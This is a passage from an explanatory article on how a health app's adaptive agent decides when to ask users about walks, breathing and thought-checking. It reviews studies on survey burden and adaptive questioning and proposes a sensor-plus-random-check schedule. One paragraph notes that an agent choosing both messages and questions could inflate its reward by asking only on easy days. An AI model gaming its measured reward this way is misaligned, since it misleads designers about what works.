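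When the agent doesn't ask, it relies on its belief, which is the probability it gives to each level of commitment. It represents this belief with 50 "particles", each a possible history of the user's commitment. Every day, the agent extends each history by a day, using a plausible estimate of how commitment changes. It then gives more weight to histories that fit the data it gets without asking, such as steps after a suggestion and unprompted activity.

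For example, suppose 30 equally weighted particles represent high commitment and 20 represent low commitment. If the user goes for an unprompted walk, which is twice as likely with high commitment, the probability of high commitment rises from 60 to 75 percent. If the agent had asked instead, every particle would take the value of the user's answer, and particles whose histories made that answer likely would gain weight. When a few particles carry most of the weight, the agent draws a new set from the old one, favoring those with more weight.

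Gao and colleagues divide the value of asking into the improvement in today's decision, which is never negative, and the question's effect on future rewards, which can be negative. Suppose that each question to the woman lowers the value of each of the next ten decisions by 0.01, a total loss of 0.10. If the agent estimates a 60 percent chance that she took her walk, asking has a net value of 0.14. At 95 percent, the net value is −0.07 because the future loss exceeds the improvement in today's decision.

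### Always asking, never asking and choosing

Gao and colleagues tested the method on 42 simulated users, each based on one HeartSteps participant. They varied how much a survey harmed commitment and how much the effect of a suggestion depended on the user's commitment. This table shows which agent did best, with average effect sizes in standard deviations:

| How much commitment changes a suggestion's effect | No harm from asking | Harm of 0.010 | Harm of 0.039 |
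|---|---|---|---|
| 0.026 | Always asks | Never asks | Never asks |
| 0.119 | Always asks | Chooses when to ask | Never asks |
| 0.191 | Always asks | Chooses when to ask | Never asks |

When asking did no harm, the agent that chose when to ask did nearly as well as the one that always asked. At the highest level of harm, it did worse at first than the agent that never asked, because it had to learn that its questions did harm, but its total reward later grew faster. Never asking worked much less well when passive data revealed nothing about commitment, and passive data never reveal the woman's thoughts on the bus.

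The agent that chose when to ask also estimated how commitment changes almost as accurately as the agent that always asked, so a few surveys were enough for this estimate.

The levels of harm in the table are tiny, yet they determine which agent does best. A designer would need roughly 10,000 days with a question and 10,000 without to detect an effect of 0.039 standard deviations in a real trial, even if every day were independent. The HeartSteps study hadn't used these surveys, so its data couldn't show how much harm they cause. Gao and colleagues chose the levels of harm themselves. They also assumed that every survey revealed the user's true commitment, with no missing or careless answers.

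An agent that chooses both messages and questions could also raise its reward by asking only on easy days, as in the earlier example. Gao and colleagues' agent would gain less from this because it estimates the reward on days when it doesn't ask. But those estimates could be wrong, so the designer should still set the rule for asking.

### Which questions can taper off

An agent that needs only the average reward can gradually stop asking about it. After several hundred answers, it may have estimated that the Friday suggestion adds about 15 walks per 100 weeks, and another answer will barely change that estimate. Gao and colleagues explain that questions about a changing state are different. Even an exact figure for how often people lose motivation doesn't show whether a particular person has lost it this week.

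Asking whether the woman went for her walk can serve either purpose. The answer is the reward for Friday's message, and it also describes her current state when the agent chooses next week's plan. The agent can therefore gradually stop asking in order to judge messages, but it may have to keep asking in order to plan, unless the phone can detect whether she walked.

Even questions about averages shouldn't stop completely. Krueger and colleagues argue for stopping on the assumption that average rewards never change, but people tire of messages, and a software update can change how a phone detects walks.

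### Choosing which questions to ask

An app can also save people time by asking fewer questions in each survey. *Just-in-time adaptive ecological momentary assessment (JITA-EMA)* (2024) found that a method that adapted its questions to the person needed fewer questions than a fixed set and classified the person's current state more accurately.

Qu, Kok and colleagues (2026), in *Active Feature Acquisition for Cost-Efficient Temporal Prediction with Reduced Participant Burden*, went further by choosing questions over several days. They used data from 204 young adults who answered daily surveys for up to 120 days, and tried to predict whether each person reported drinking alcohol. The daily survey had 149 items in 31 groups, on topics such as mood, urges to drink and social experiences. The data also included 35 measures from the start of the study, including personality and drinking motives.

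Qu and colleagues first trained a neural network to choose which groups to ask about, balancing prediction errors against a penalty of 1 for each group. They then trained simple decision trees to copy its choices. Each tree covers one day in a ten-day period and uses at most three checks of earlier answers to select that day's questions or skip the day, so a researcher can follow it on paper.

In the version described in detail, the average cost was 42.73 per ten-day period. If each starting measure also costs 1, asking everything would cost 345, so the reduction is about 88 percent. The trees used 13 of the starting measures, which leaves about three groups of questions a day instead of 31.

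This version had an AUC of 0.750, where 0.5 is chance. Qu and colleagues call the loss in accuracy minimal, but its size is hard to judge because they plot the AUC with all the items without stating the value. The trees were less accurate than the neural network at the same cost. In a simpler test with simulated data, the AUC was 0.968 for the trees and 0.969 for the network.

The reduction is calculated from surveys that people had already completed in full, so it doesn't show whether they would answer a shorter survey more often or more carefully. Qu and colleagues also tested the trees on later data from the same study, not on a new group of people. None of the trees included questions about anger, shame or nervousness. Those feelings may add little to a prediction of drinking, but a therapist would probably want to know about them.

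*Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model* (Ahmadi, Shi and Banad, 2026) describes a system that chose 6 of 18 questions for the next prompt and a delay of 30 minutes to 12 hours, using data from 79 students. A simple statistical model recommended a choice, then a language model made the final choice and explained it. The statistical model scored 0.852 alone and 0.832 with the language model, where a score of 1 matches a reference selection made with knowledge of the next answers. One expert involved in the project usually preferred the combined system's responses to the comparison responses. Nobody answered the adapted surveys, and the data included only occasions when the student had completed the next prompt.

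### What carries over to coping skills

The woman's app has only three main questions, so skipping some evenings would help more than choosing among the questions. For each skill, the app should still ask when its estimate is uncertain and the answer could change a decision. Qu and colleagues' readable rules would also suit therapy, because a therapist could see why the app asked about breathing on Tuesday.

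None of these studies tested its method on coping-skill practice. The harm from an extra question is unknown. The evidence on reactivity suggests that questions may also increase practice. The values of 1, 0.6 and 0.4 are invented. A designer could ask therapists how much worse it is to repeat a plan that failed than to simplify one that worked, then check whether reasonable changes in their answers would affect when the app asks a question.

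### A procedure for the three skills

The app could use both questions and sensors for the first three weeks, while the agent collects data without learning from it. m-Path's *How passive sensing can personalize ESM / EMA prompting* similarly recommends ordinary timed prompts first, then sensor-triggered prompts once there is enough data to tell what is typical for each person. For example, 45 minutes without moving may be unusual for one person but normal for someone with a desk job.

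Each person has only three planned walks in three weeks, too few to estimate error rates for any one person. With 200 users, the designer would have about 600 planned walks to compare with people's answers. Each phone could make the comparison itself and contribute only to the totals.

After that, the questions become sparse:

| Skill | First three weeks | Afterwards | Random checks |
|---|---|---|---|
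| Walk with Jo | Phone check, and a question on every planned day | Ask unless the phone confirms the walk | After one in ten confirmed walks |
| Paced breathing | Watch, and a question every evening | Ask when the watch has no usable data | One evening every two weeks |
| Checking thoughts | A question every evening | Ask on two random evenings a week | The same two evenings |

Whether to ask about breathing practice depends on how accurately the watch detects it. Suppose that she practices on 40 percent of days, and that the watch has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 for each day. The chance that she practiced is 84 percent if the watch detects a session and 13 percent if it doesn't. With the same values as for the walk, the benefit of asking would be 0.09 in the first case and 0.08 in the second. Both are just below the burden of asking, 0.10, so a slightly less accurate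 watch would justify more questions.

Under this calculation, the agent would ask about checking thoughts almost every evening, because no sensor reduces the uncertainty about whether she did it. Asking on two random evenings a week is a compromise that would produce at most 16 answers in eight weeks. If she practiced on 40 percent of days, the margin of error would be about 24 percentage points. That is precise enough to notice that she has almost stopped practicing but not to judge the effect of one message, so the agent would have to learn which messages work from many users' answers.

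If the watch has no usable data on one day a week, she will answer about four questions a week, compared with 15 in the first three weeks. Questions that fall on the same evening should all appear on one screen.

The random checks reveal errors that the other questions would miss. If the app asked only about unconfirmed walks, the designer would never discover that an update had made phones confirm walks that didn't happen. If the specificity of the walk check fell from 0.90 to 0.70, the share of wrong confirmations would rise from 8 to 20 percent, and the designer would need about 50 answers to have an 80 percent chance of noticing. With 200 users, random checks would provide about ten answers a week, so collecting 50 would take around five weeks. Because the app asks about only one confirmed walk in ten, each of these answers has to count ten times when the designer estimates how often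 people practice.

Even with these checks, about nine in ten questions about the walk would come when the phone hadn't confirmed one. The woman may notice the pattern and feel accused. The app should tell her at the start that a question doesn't mean she is suspected of staying at home, and it should use the same neutral wording every time.

If her answers to the random prompts no longer match the sensors, or if she gets a new phone or watch, the app should go back to asking every time for a week or two. No sensor measures thoughts, so the only check there is for the coder to read her written answers occasionally.
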